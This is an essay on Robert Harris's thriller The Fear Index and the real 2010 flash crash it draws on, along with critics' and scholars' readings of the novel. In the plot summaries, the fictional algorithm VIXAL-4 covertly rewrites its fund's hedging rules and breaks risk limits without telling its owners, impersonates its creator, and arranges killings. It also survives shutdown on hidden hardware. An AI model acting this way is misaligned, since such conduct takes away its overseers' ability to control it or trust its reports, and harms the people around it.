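# Robert Harris's The Fear Index and its self-preserving trading algorithm, VIXAL-4

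## The financial crisis, the flash crash and the making of the novel

*The Fear Index* is a 2011 thriller by the British novelist Robert Harris about a hedge fund in Geneva, the American physicist who founded it, and the fund's trading program, VIXAL-4. Cultural Anthropology's *The Fear Index and Frankenstein Finance* describes the program as the fourth iteration of a "machine-learning algorithm" that trades automatically on markets around the world. VIXAL-4 profits from fear, acts against the people who could stop it and survives its creator's attempt to destroy it. The fictional program is still of interest because AI researchers now test real systems for self-preservation. Harris set the story on 6 May 2010, the day of a real and strange collapse in US share prices.

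### Some finance

A hedge fund invests money for wealthy people and institutions, under lighter regulation than an ordinary fund, and it can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. To bet on a fall, it can take a short position. The fund borrows a share, sells it at $100, buys it back after the price drops to $70 and returns it to the lender. It keeps the $30 difference, less costs. If the price rises to $150 instead, the fund loses $50, and in principle the loss has no limit.

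A put option is a safer way to make the same bet. It gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, say $90, until a certain date. If the share falls to $60, that right is worth $30. If the share never falls below $90, the owner loses only what the option cost.

Hedging means holding positions that offset one another. Suppose a fund buys shares in one carmaker and shorts another. A general fall in the market hurts the first position and helps the second by about as much, so the fund's profit depends on which carmaker does better and hardly at all on the market. Hedging can also work as plain insurance: an investor who owns a lot of shares and is worried about them can sell something that tracks the whole market. (The trade at the centre of the flash crash was a hedge of this second sort.)

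The VIX, from which VIXAL-4 takes its name, is an index of how much investors expect the US stock market to swing over the next 30 days. The Chicago Board Options Exchange calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. When investors are nervous, they pay more for options, which raises the VIX. The VIX is an annual percentage, so the expected swing over a month is the VIX divided by the square root of 12. A VIX of 20 implies a typical move of about 5.8% in the next month, and a VIX of 40 implies about 11.5%.

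*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, gives the VIX's nickname as the "fear index". The nickname is a little loose because, as the report points out, a high VIX implies a wider range of gains as well as losses. The VIX averaged 32.69 in 2008, the year of the financial crisis, and 19.58 in the months of 2010 before the flash crash.

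Algorithmic trading is buying and selling by computer program. Some programs only carry out a human decision, for instance by splitting one huge order into thousands of small ones. Others choose the trades themselves. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied a market with more than 15,000 active accounts. On the three days before the crash, about 15 high-frequency accounts did 34% of the trading.

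### How Harris came to the subject

Harris had the idea for the novel long before he chose its setting. In *"The Fear Index," by Robert Harris*, an interview with Jeff Glor of CBS News, he said that more than 12 years earlier he had thought of writing a *1984* for the 21st century, in which the threat to freedom would come from a private corporation with new technology rather than the state. He kept returning to the idea while writing other books. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, finance seemed to him the best setting for the story.

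The other model was *Frankenstein*, according to KNPR's *Robert Harris, In 'Fear' Of A Financial Frankenstein*, the public-radio version of an interview with Steve Inskeep. Mary Shelley's scientist loses control of what he makes, whereas the people in power in George Orwell's novel use machines to stay there. Harris's remarks to Inskeep are closer to Shelley's story. He said the network of computers behind the markets is not alive in any recognisable sense, yet shapes people's lives while staying slightly outside human control.

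Harris came to novels from political journalism and saw the subject as political. In *We Have Nothing To Fear But The Fear Index Itself* (Burke, 2011), he called the economic crisis "a colossal story", bigger than 9/11. He said people underrated it because it had no burning towers to look at. Harris also told Inskeep that a writer interested in power should now look at computers and financial markets, which were nearer the cutting edge than conventional political parties.

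The worry underneath all this was about who serves whom. Machines were supposed to work for people by making markets more efficient, Harris told KNPR, but one had the sense that "human beings have started to work for the machine". Harris offered this as a feeling and gave no account of how it would come about. One piece of the invention did turn out to be real, though. In the novel, Hoffman's program tracks fear-related words on the internet and trades on them. "I thought I was making it up," Harris said, only to find after finishing the book that trading programs already read what was trending on Facebook and Twitter. (Research on trading by the mood of words has a history of its own since then.)

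Harris had just started writing when the flash crash happened, and he said it could have come straight out of the book. KNPR's account presents the crash as the catalyst for the novel, which slightly overstates its role. By the chronology Harris gave Glor, he had already decided to write about a corporation, computers and finance.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Trading was already going badly before the flash crash. Investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and at about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the regulators' main report, published on 1 October 2010. Most of the activity was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 and was then worth roughly $55,000. By 2:30 p.m. outstanding orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion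 to $2.65 billion. The market was losing liquidity, the capacity to absorb a big order without a big change in price.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that sold at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours for an earlier sale of this size, which combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time.

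High-frequency traders probably bought the first batches. They don't like to hold much, so once they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts they started selling too, and between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the E-mini fell about 3%. Their heavy trading also made the program sell faster, because of the 9% rule. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new long-term buyers have appeared. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they began with. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

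At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause eased some of the selling pressure and brought buyers back, and the E-mini began to recover, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m.

A second crisis then followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had designed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and the systems did so at about the same time. Staff had to work out whether the prices on their screens were real, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Orders to trade at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and some shares sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40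 p.m. levels. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m.

The CFTC and SEC figures for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and for the VIX show how brief it was:

| New York time | Dow | Points below previous close | VIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 10,712 | 156 | 28.60 |
| 2:45 to 2:47 p.m. (the Dow's low) | 9,873 | 995 | 40.26 (at 2:46) |
| 2:50 p.m. | 10,232 | 636 | not given |
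| Close | 10,520 | 348 | 32.80 |

At its lowest point, the crash had briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The famous 1,000-point fall is measured from the previous day's close, although *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) places all of it within four and a half minutes. The main indices were already down more than 4% when the plunge began, and they fell another 5 to 6% during it.

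### Who or what caused it

The regulators attributed the crash to a large sell order, placed in a nervous market and carried out by a program that ignored price, and to the way other programs reacted to it. The sell program followed a fixed rule that a person had chosen, and none of these events required a machine that could learn or had goals of its own. The regulators did not name the seller. MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

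Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, read the report in *Crash Cart* as showing "no one culprit", and the sales figures partly support this. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term sellers as a group had sold more than 80,000, and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000. The program's sales were therefore less than half of the long-term selling, but they were larger than the gap of about 30,000 contracts between long-term sales and purchases. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the report, conceded in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the program's individual sales did not closely match the moves in price. Berman argued that the order changed how everyone else behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread.

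Berman also rejected both popular views of high-frequency traders, that they had forced the market down and that they had steadied it. He said they "did ride that wave down". He also described how Procter & Gamble, normally a very stable share, was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, when nobody in the entire market would put up the roughly $25 million needed to buy it at the 23% discount. The SEC then needed about three months to gather the share-trading data into a single database, and mostly analysed it minute by minute, although the firms involved were trading in milliseconds. This gives some support to Harris's sense that nobody had a grip on the markets.

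The most detailed later work is by a group of economists, some of whom had worked for the CFTC. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether those traders had behaved unusually. They compared, second by second, how holdings moved with the price in the 16 short-term accounts that had been most active over the three days before the crash. While prices were falling on 6 May, the pattern in these accounts was essentially the same as on the earlier days, but the pattern for slower short-term traders changed.

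This does not fully clear the high-frequency accounts, because their ordinary trading was not all that reassuring. A traditional market maker buys when others are selling, whereas these accounts tended to get in just ahead of a price change. On normal days they did 34% of the aggressive buying (buying that takes up someone else's standing offer), but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price rose, and only 15% in the first 100 after. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, which is very little compared with an order for 75,000. The 2011 finding and the later one are therefore consistent, since trading habits that do little harm on a normal day can make a crash worse.

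The regulators based part of their account on an early version of this research, so it is not an independent check on them. Others have disputed parts of the story. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the big seller never sent orders that would trade immediately, which would make it hard to argue that the program was what drove prices down. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were of that kind, but they put more weight on a possible breakdown in the usual link between the E-mini and the fund that tracks the same index on the stock market.

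In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a house near Heathrow Airport, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's spoofing had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, admitting to thousands of fake orders between 2009 and 2014 and at least $12.8 million in illicit gains. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, which summarises the plea, does not mention the flash crash. The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted to allegations in its complaint in a proposed settlement of the civil case. He could, however, admit to faking orders without knowing how they affected the market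 on the afternoon of the crash.

A study by Aldrich and colleagues, which Fortune (2016) reported as the first to examine the day's trading at the level of milliseconds, backed the regulators' original account and found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They instead blamed market conditions that day and a large sell order "implemented in a particularly dislocating manner", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. This does not strictly contradict the CFTC, which had alleged only that Sarao contributed to the crash. How much he contributed is still disputed, as is how much of the blame belongs to the fast traders. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, and the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that the bogus trades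 "may have contributed" to the crash.

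## The plot, and what VIXAL-4 does

*The Fear Index* covers about 24 hours in Geneva, starting at midnight. Geneva is six hours ahead of New York in May, so the flash crash comes at about 8:45 p.m., near the end of the story.

### The people

Alexander Hoffmann is a 42-year-old American who moved to Switzerland to work at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He helped create the computer systems that analyse data from its Large Hadron Collider, according to Bend Bulletin's *The Fear Index* (2012), but his real interest was artificial intelligence. According to Nitzan and Bichler's *The Capitalist Algorithm* (2014), his self-teaching program became too clever too quickly and began to get into CERN's own computer system, and CERN dismissed him after he refused to restrain it. He also had a nervous breakdown at CERN. As Complete Review's *The Fear Index* points out, Harris holds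 back the reason for the dismissal until late in the book, so for most of the story the reader doesn't know that Hoffmann has already lost control of a program like this once.

Hugo Quarry, a charming Englishman from the City of London, recruited Hoffmann into finance and is now chief executive of their firm, Hoffmann Investment Technologies. Their fund manages about $10 billion and has returned 83% over three years. Hoffmann's wife, Gabrielle, is an artist who copies medical scans onto sheets of glass and stacks the sheets to make a figure that seems to float. Ganapathi Rajamani is the fund's chief risk officer, whose job is to object when it bets too much. Jean-Claude Leclerc is an ageing Geneva police inspector.

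### The day

The American edition of *The Fear Index* (Harris, 2012) opens with Hoffmann in his study, reading Charles Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872). The book, a first edition worth perhaps $15,000, came by courier from a dealer in Amsterdam with no message, and the dealer's slip marks the pages on fear. Hoffmann had been meaning to buy a copy but hadn't ordered one, and both Gabrielle and Quarry say it isn't from them.

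Later that night Hoffmann hears noises and finds a man with long grey hair sharpening the kitchen knives. The intruder, who has got past an elaborate alarm system, knocks Hoffmann out with a fire extinguisher. Leclerc, who comes to investigate, doubts Hoffmann's account. Hoffmann has a brain scan after the attack, and the possibility of a tumour gives him another reason to distrust his mind.

In the morning Hoffmann and Quarry present VIXAL-4 to very rich investors. The program bets heavily against an airline, Vista Airways, and soon afterwards television news reports that one of its planes has crashed in Moscow. Rajamani objects to the risks, but the partners ignore him, and the investors commit a huge sum.

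Gabrielle's exhibition opens the same day. Leclerc turns up and tells her about her husband's breakdown at CERN, which she hadn't known about. Then someone anonymously buys every piece. She assumes the buyer is her husband, feels humiliated and walks out on him.

Hoffmann traces the intruder, a man named Karp, to a hotel room. Someone posing as Hoffmann had found Karp online and arranged for him to kill Hoffmann, as if Hoffmann wanted help dying. The two men fight, Karp's neck breaks, and Hoffmann arranges the room to make the death look like suicide. Leclerc soon sees through the staged forensic evidence.

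By now VIXAL-4 is taking risks that the staff think the fund can't sustain. Quarry responds by firing Rajamani for insubordination. Hoffmann learns that a hacker has stolen his medical records, and that someone posing as him has had cameras installed in his home and office. Quarry finds that Hoffmann is the legal owner of the building the firm supposedly rents, and of a warehouse in an industrial district. Hoffmann decides to shut VIXAL-4 down and leave the company to Quarry. Rajamani threatens to report the firm to the authorities, leaves, and dies in the lift shaft. Hoffmann goes after him, only just escapes the descending lift, and concludes that the program has turned on them.

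Hoffmann buys 100 litres of petrol and sets fire to the warehouse during the flash crash, intending to die with VIXAL-4. Gabrielle and Quarry talk him out of staying in the fire, and he jumps from the roof and survives with severe injuries. Leclerc, meanwhile, has found Rajamani's body, the second body that points to Hoffmann. Quarry goes back to the firm, learns that VIXAL-4 is still trading and has made an enormous profit from the crash, and lets it carry on.

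### How VIXAL-4 makes money

Andreasen, Eliassen and Tygstrup (2017) write in *Fremtidshandel*, a Danish article on the novel, that the first version of the program learned from the VIX itself. VIXAL-4 uses a far wider range of sources. Salon's *Robert Harris' sci-fi thriller, ripped from the business headlines* (2012) quotes Hoffmann telling the investors that the fund began with little except financial statistics, and that almost everything people write, buy or look at now leaves a digital trail a computer can search. Cultural Anthropology lists the program's sources as market data, news stories and, as the reader eventually discovers, terrorist websites.

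VIXAL-4 measures how often fear-related words such as "panic", "dread" and "anthrax" appear in the media, compares that frequency with recent swings in prices, and uses the results to guide its trades. Hoffmann describes the aim as isolating the part of a price that "derives entirely from predictable patterns of human behaviour" (quoted in Arch, 2021, *The global financial crisis and its aftermath*). He chose fear because he thinks it is the strongest emotion, and his team found it fairly easy to separate from the noise of the others. Another reason he gives is that people "always behave in such predictable ways when they're frightened" (quoted in Tonkin, 2011, *Robert Harris*). VIXAL-4 does not panic, so it can take the other side of frightened investors' trades.

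Hoffmann also tells the investors that markets have become more volatile because the internet is creating an epidemic of fear. The National's *Robert Harris* reports that Hoffmann draws a comparison with the Cold War, an age of paranoia when markets were still relatively stable, so danger alone can't be what makes prices swing. The comparison works in a sales pitch, but it is weak evidence because much besides the internet had changed in finance since then.

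The pitch has a bigger gap. Fear words and price swings would also rise together if journalists wrote about crashes after they happened, and nobody can make money from that. For VIXAL-4 to profit, the fear words have to appear before the price moves, even if only by minutes.

Hoffmann calls VIXAL-4 an "autonomous machine-learning algorithm" and expects it to improve as it collects more data. Quarry says the algorithm can learn what to look for and then teach itself what to look for next. So it could have learned that jihadist websites were useful without anyone telling it to read them.

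At the start of the day, VIXAL-4 still needs human approval for some trades. Just after midnight it proposes shorting another three million Procter & Gamble shares at $62, doubling the position to six million. The dealer on duty asks Hoffmann to approve the trade, and he emails back "OK". In the real crash, Procter & Gamble shares were briefly down 36%. A fall of that size from $62 would have given the fund a paper gain of about $134 million, although buying back six million shares would have pushed the price up again.

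### The Vista Airways trade

VIXAL-4 buys 12.5 million options to sell Vista Airways shares at €7.28, according to *The politics of algorithmic finance*, a review essay on the novel. The essay calls this a short position and The National says the program short-sells the shares, but an option to sell is a put, so the most the fund can lose is what it paid. The investors are sceptical because the companies VIXAL-4 is betting against seem to be doing well. Then footage of the plane crash appears on Bloomberg and CNBC.

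At this point it looks as if the program either foresaw the disaster or caused it. Harris leaves that open for nearly 100 pages and then gives a more ordinary answer. Terrorists brought the plane down, and a warning had appeared on a jihadist website "while the plane was still in the air". VIXAL-4 read the warning and traded on it before the market reacted. It had no part in the attack. (It also had no way of turning a warning into anything except a trade, as far as the demonstration shows.)

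Suppose that each option covers one share and that the price falls from €7.28 to €5.28, a drop invented for illustration. Each option is then worth €2, and 12.5 million of them are worth €25 million. If the options cost 40 cents each, the fund paid €5 million and makes a profit of €20 million.

Here VIXAL-4 only has to predict the fall, but a trader who held the same options and could move the price would have a reason to cause one. Suppose selling a million borrowed shares would push the price down to €5.28. The trader sells them on the way down for about €6.28 on average and, at worst, buys them back at €7.28 after the price recovers, losing about €1 million. But the options bring in €25 million if the trader can cash them in while the price is low. With only 100,000 options, the gain would be €200,000 and the scheme would lose money. So the incentive depends on how large the bet is compared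 with the cost of moving the price.

Hedging removes most of the incentive to push the price down. In a flashback that Andreasen and colleagues quote, Quarry explains the idea to Hoffmann with a bet on the colour of Gabrielle's underwear. He would put $1 million on black and $950,000 on any other colour. At even odds he wins or loses only $50,000, and if he guesses right 55% of the time he makes an average of $5,000 per bet, which adds up over thousands of bets. If the fund hedged its Vista options in the same proportion, it would own 11.875 million Vista shares. The fall to €5.28 would cost it €23.75 million on the shares, leaving a gain of €1.25 million before paying for the options, so spending €1 million to cause the fall would no longer make sense.

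### The fund without its hedges

VIXAL-4 removes this restraint during the day. It shorts heavily, beyond what the fund's built-in controls allow and its available cash can cover. Andreasen and colleagues write that it rewrites the fund's hedging rules to keep these positions, without telling the owners. A staff member says the book, meaning the fund's whole set of positions, has "gone all out of shape".

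This makes a very large difference in a crash. A fund that shorts $1 billion of shares and owns $950 million of others makes about $4.5 million if everything falls by 9%, which is roughly how far the Dow was down at its low on 6 May. Without the shares it owns, it makes $90 million. But it would also lose $90 million if everything rose by 9%, and it was Rajamani's job to watch for that kind of risk.

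Nitzan and Bichler think VIXAL-4 caused the crash it profited from. On their reading, its built-in goal is to beat the average investor, and a crash helps by lowering everyone else's returns and raising those of a fund that has bet on the fall. *The politics of algorithmic finance* likewise describes the program as running amok and creating a frenzy in the market. The Vista arithmetic shows that VIXAL-4 at least had an incentive to cause a crash.

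VIXAL-4 has an incentive to cause the crash, but that does not show that it did. The narrator's description of the crash, which Arch quotes, involves many programs, with "algorithms sniffing and sniping at one another" as they search for liquidity. Prices in Europe and the United States had been falling all week when the novel opens, so VIXAL-4 is betting on a decline that has already begun. Salon notes that Harris also includes real testimony to Congress about the crash by Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC. This ties the fictional crash to a real one in which no such program existed. A very large short seller would make a falling market fall further, so it is fair to call VIXAL-4 a contributor, but the claim that it set off the crash is an interpretation.

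### Acting as Hoffmann

VIXAL-4 has no body, and almost everything sinister in the story happens by email, online order or bank transfer. The algorithm orders the Darwin book, moves money between Hoffmann's accounts, commissions the cameras, buys Gabrielle's art and acquires the office building. It also recruits Karp and equips the warehouse as a spare data centre so that trading can continue if the main servers go down. Each time, the records lead back to Hoffmann, who remembers none of it.

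Hoffmann has banned paper from his company and fines employees who bring in so much as a pen. The firm outsources its security, legal work, accounting, technical support and cleaning, and rents even its furniture. When Hoffmann wants something done, he sends a message and a contractor does it. A program with his passwords and money can therefore do nearly everything he can, and the contractors have no reason to suspect anything.

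For most of the day Hoffmann suspects that someone is framing him or that he is losing his mind. At one point he thinks that if his mind were an algorithm he would shut it down. The story shows the orders, the deeds, the arrangement with Karp and two men dead, but it doesn't directly show that VIXAL-4 was responsible. Hoffmann eventually infers from these that VIXAL-4 was behind them all and used the lift as a weapon. Andreasen and colleagues say in their English summary that it remains unclear whether the program has overpowered him or he is psychotic.

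The ending makes the second possibility hard to defend. VIXAL-4 goes on trading while Hoffmann lies unconscious, so it doesn't need him. He could have set up the spare machines during an earlier episode and forgotten, which would explain how the trading continues without any intention behind it, but not why the company's slogan also changes.

### What it is for, and why it survives

Hoffmann begins with an understatement, that VIXAL-4 may be making decisions "not entirely compatible with our interest". Later he decides that it is purely mechanical, without emotion or conscience, and that its only purpose is "the self-interested pursuit of survival through the accumulation of money". He thinks that one could no more judge it morally than one could judge a shark, because it is just behaving like a hedge fund. (Hedge funds do not as a rule arrange the deaths of their founders.)

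In this account VIXAL-4 makes money in order to survive, although Hoffmann built it to make money. He could be wrong about which goal comes first. A program that only pursued profit would still have reason to keep itself running, since it earns nothing once switched off, and to get rid of a risk officer who wanted to restrain it. VIXAL-4's actions fit either explanation, and the novel never gives the program's own view, apart from the slogan.

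The fire destroys the warehouse and its machines. Quarry has watched them burn, so when Lin Ju-Long, who works at the fund, tells him that VIXAL is still trading, he says it can't be. Lin answers that it must have "other hardware we don't know about". No one in the story establishes more than that. Quarry guesses that it could be in an industrial zone in Asia, on an empty floor of an office block in London or Mumbai, or spread over a hundred thousand home computers. Nitzan and Bichler go further and place it in every computer memory and every program, but the plot needs only one copy in a second building, with access to the fund's accounts.

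In Hoffmann's original slogan, the company of the future will have no paper or inventory, will be entirely digital, and "has arrived". The last chapter includes a version written by VIXAL-4, in which the company will have no workers or managers, will be "a digital entity", and "will be alive".

Quarry is a manager, so the new slogan ought to bother him. As chief executive of the company whose money VIXAL-4 trades, he could at least try to cut it off from its accounts and brokers, which the fire did not touch. The obvious reason he doesn't is the profit. Cultural Anthropology notes that he measures VIXAL-4's successes by which parts of his new yacht they will pay for, and he had earlier said that he gets richer every day without being sure how. With Hoffmann in hospital, nobody at the firm is left to argue with him.

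Quarry also seems afraid. He thinks of VIXAL-4 as all around him, in the air he breathes, then looks up at a hidden camera and gives it "the slightest bow of obeisance" (quoted in Complete Review). Andreasen and colleagues read the bow as submission, the only alternative the novel offers to Hoffmann's ruin. Greed would be enough to explain why Quarry leaves the program running, but the bow suggests he also thinks something is watching him.

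## How critics, scholars and the 2022 television series treated the story

### The reviews

Most reviewers in 2011 and 2012 enjoyed *The Fear Index*, including several who didn't believe the ending. Complete Review, a website that collects and grades book reviews, lists 19 reviews of the novel and sums up the consensus as "solid thriller". It graded six of them, all B or higher. One of the two A grades went to The Economist, whose reviewer called the plot wholly implausible but said this didn't spoil the fun.

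Critics who praised the novel largely praised its subject. According to The Week, John Gapper wrote in the Financial Times that finance ought to suit drama but usually produces "dud novels". He admired Harris for writing about what hedge funds do, when many thriller writers use banks only as a backdrop for money-laundering. David Sexton of the Evening Standard thought the book's real interest was how people take, hold and lose power. The National's *Robert Harris inside the machine* compared Harris to Graham Greene. In 2012 the Crime Writers' Association shortlisted the novel for its Ian Fleming Steel Dagger. The bookseller Lovereading quotes the judges on its "intriguingly ambiguous take on the Frankenstein story".

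Hostile reviewers mostly objected to the later chapters. M. A. Orthofer, reviewing the novel for Complete Review in April 2012, liked the set-up but thought Harris wasted it by turning a book about markets into one about artificial intelligence getting out of control. Orthofer argued that no program could handle so much information so efficiently, and that even ordering a book in Hoffmann's name, one of VIXAL-4's simpler actions, would take a cognitive ability "very far beyond any contemporary computer program". On this view, the novel fails as a warning because it reassures readers that nothing of the kind will happen, "at least not in the immediate future", when ordinary automated trading could have given them plenty to worry about.

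Margaret Harris and Matin Durrani called the story "entertaining if ultimately ridiculous" in their Physics World column *Between the lines*, and complained that Hoffmann does little for physicists' image. They did enjoy the scientific detail, such as a security code of 1729, the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³).

Reviewers also disagreed about whether it matters that the villain is so easy to spot. Newsday's *Paranoia runs deep in The Fear Index by Robert Harris* considered it a flaw that most readers will identify the villain within about ten pages, while the characters take until the last few chapters. Mail & Guardian's *Son of HAL feeds on fear* (2011) argued that this early recognition creates the tension, because readers see that VIXAL-4 is a financial version of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and wait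 to learn how far it has slipped out of control. Harris opens with a quotation from *Frankenstein*, so he can hardly have meant to hide the villain, but making it so obvious also makes Hoffmann, supposedly a computer genius, look slow.

The most political complaint appeared in The New Republic. Christopher Bray, in *Thriller Default Swaps*, accepted the premise as the logical end of current market strategies but thought the book taught little about finance. He was no wiser about short selling after reading about Quarry's bet on the colour of a woman's underwear, but the Mail & Guardian's reviewer claimed to understand hedge funds for the first time. Both reactions make sense, since the bet explains hedging decently but leaves out short selling.

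Bray's larger objection was that Harris had not explained the ideology behind the crisis. For thirty years, Bray wrote, governments in rich countries had followed the "Washington consensus", a programme of free markets and light regulation, with a faith that economics could explain every part of human life. Bray called this approach mechanistic and thought Harris had missed a chance to expose it in a story about a runaway machine. The objection has some merit, since one odd genius builds VIXAL-4 and a reader could finish the book thinking that finance would be fine if people like Hoffmann stayed at CERN. But Charles Cumming, in The Spectator, thought Harris had skewered the "hubris and greed of the financial classes", and Quarry's behaviour supports that view.

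### The machine or its owners

Nitzan and Bichler offer the kind of explanation that Bray wanted. They think of capitalism as a system of power that people measure in money. The usual account, they write, instead describes a real economy that makes things and a financial layer on top that has grown too strong. In their view, investors are driven by the need to grow faster than everyone else, not just to get richer.

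It follows that destroying wealth can be as good as creating it. Suppose the average investor makes 8% in a year and a fund makes 10%. The fund has beaten the average by two percentage points. If a crash then costs the average investor 9%, a fund that sat in cash and earned nothing is nine points ahead, and a fund that bet everything against the market is about 18 points ahead. (The timing matters a great deal. By the close on 6 May 2010 the Dow was down only 3.2%, so a fund that held its bet until then would have led by about six points.)

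Nitzan and Bichler conclude that VIXAL-4's intelligence is "anything but autonomous". They accept that it becomes self-aware and breaks its own rules, but argue that its purpose was never its own. In their account Hoffmann is no freer, since financial physicists are "puppets on a chain" who automate investment because capital requires it. They say the winners are those who can create or predict waves of fear and take income from people who don't see them coming. They also treat Hoffmann's remark that nobody could pass moral judgement on VIXAL-4 as a sign that automation gives capitalists an excuse to avoid responsibility for what their money does.

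The argument applies too broadly. If anything that serves the drive to beat the average lacks autonomy, then Quarry lacks it too, and the word no longer distinguishes a program from a person. The drive also explains why VIXAL-4 drops the hedges, but it doesn't obviously explain why the program buys a first edition of Darwin and every work in Gabrielle's exhibition.

In *The politics of algorithmic finance* (2015), Hansen, a scholar at Copenhagen Business School, sees more danger in the machine itself. When Hoffmann worries that VIXAL-4's decisions may not suit "our interest", Hansen takes him to mean the interest of human beings, since the program already serves the company's interest by making excellent profits. On this reading, a program can do exactly what the firm built it for and still threaten everyone, including its owners.

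Hansen compares the trading floor in the novel with the one in Tom Wolfe's *The Bonfire of the Vanities* (1987). Wolfe's bond traders sweat and shout, while at Hoffmann's firm about four dozen mathematicians and physicists whisper in front of their screens and look after the algorithm instead of trading. The work has changed, but the people in Harris's room could still, in principle, object. Rajamani does, and Quarry fires him.

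The essay also defends using fiction as evidence. Hansen argues that trading by algorithm is extremely hard to observe, and that scientific studies and journalism handle some parts of it badly, especially the dream of a perfect trading program and the fear of losing control of one. A novelist is free to imagine both. Hansen's example is the Vista Airways trade, which he compares with what happened in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House and the Dow briefly fell 143.5 points. He argues that in both cases the algorithms read the news and traded on it, as their designers intended.

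The comparison is a good one, but only the real incident shows that markets can behave this way. The novel can offer an idea of what to look for and a record of what people feared in 2011. Hansen more or less concedes this, writing that literature cannot define reality by itself and that the algorithms of 2015 were not sophisticated enough to threaten the world economy. Something "hard to observe" can also still be observed, as economists showed when they eventually reconstructed the flash crash second by second.

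Arch makes a related case in a finance journal, reading the novel alongside David Hare's play *The Power of Yes* and Justin Cartwright's novel *Other People's Money*. She argues that such fiction lets us see the financial crisis as a crisis of innovation, in which financiers thought their new models and products managed risk when they were creating new risks. Arch borrows a scheme that sorts incomplete knowledge into four states. Under risk, we know the possible outcomes and their odds. Under uncertainty, we know the outcomes but not the odds, and under ambiguity, the outcomes themselves are in doubt. Under ignorance, we know neither the outcomes nor the odds.

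Finance is best equipped to handle the first state, but VIXAL-4 belongs in the last. Rajamani can calculate what a large unhedged position might lose, but he can't assign a probability to the fund's software hiring a killer, because nobody has listed that as a possible outcome. Arch's reading suits *The Fear Index* better than it suits the 2008 crisis, which required bad mortgages and heavy borrowing but not a learning machine.

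Paul Langley, a scholar of finance writing for Cultural Anthropology, accepts that today's markets are monstrous but objects to the book's vision of "Frankenstein finance". If readers see finance as a creature that has escaped its maker, they are left with only despair or destruction, like Hoffmann, who despairs and burns the building down. Langley finds more hope in social science research, which he thinks has shown that seemingly automatic markets depend on particular machines, techniques and people, and that these are fragile and could be arranged differently. Understanding this makes room for political disagreement about how markets should work.

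The flash crash gives Langley some support, since a five-second pause at one exchange helped the market recover. The plot does too, because VIXAL-4 depends on leases, bank accounts, brokers and contractors. But a fragile market is not necessarily easy to govern. Langley also reports his own response to the novel and offers no evidence about other readers. Orthofer expected nearly the opposite effect, that people would smile and forget about it, although neither response would lead anyone to demand better rules.

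These scholars disagree about both who the villain is and what makes the situation dangerous. Nitzan and Bichler blame a system of ownership that controls even the owners, whereas Hansen is more worried about a machine that no longer needs people. For Langley, much of the danger is the belief that nobody can intervene. The novel's last chapter makes it hard to blame only the machine, because VIXAL-4 survives the fire and then a well-paid person decides to leave it running.

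### Animals, panic and madness

In *Animality and Ideology in Contemporary Economic Discourse*, Crosthwaite (2013) argues that economic man, traditionally portrayed in textbooks as a sort of calculating machine, is increasingly portrayed as an animal. The change appears in behavioural finance, which studies investors' mistakes, in "neuroeconomics", and in recent fiction about markets. According to Hansen, Crosthwaite's analysis of *The Fear Index* focuses mainly on its animal metaphors and their links with behavioural finance.

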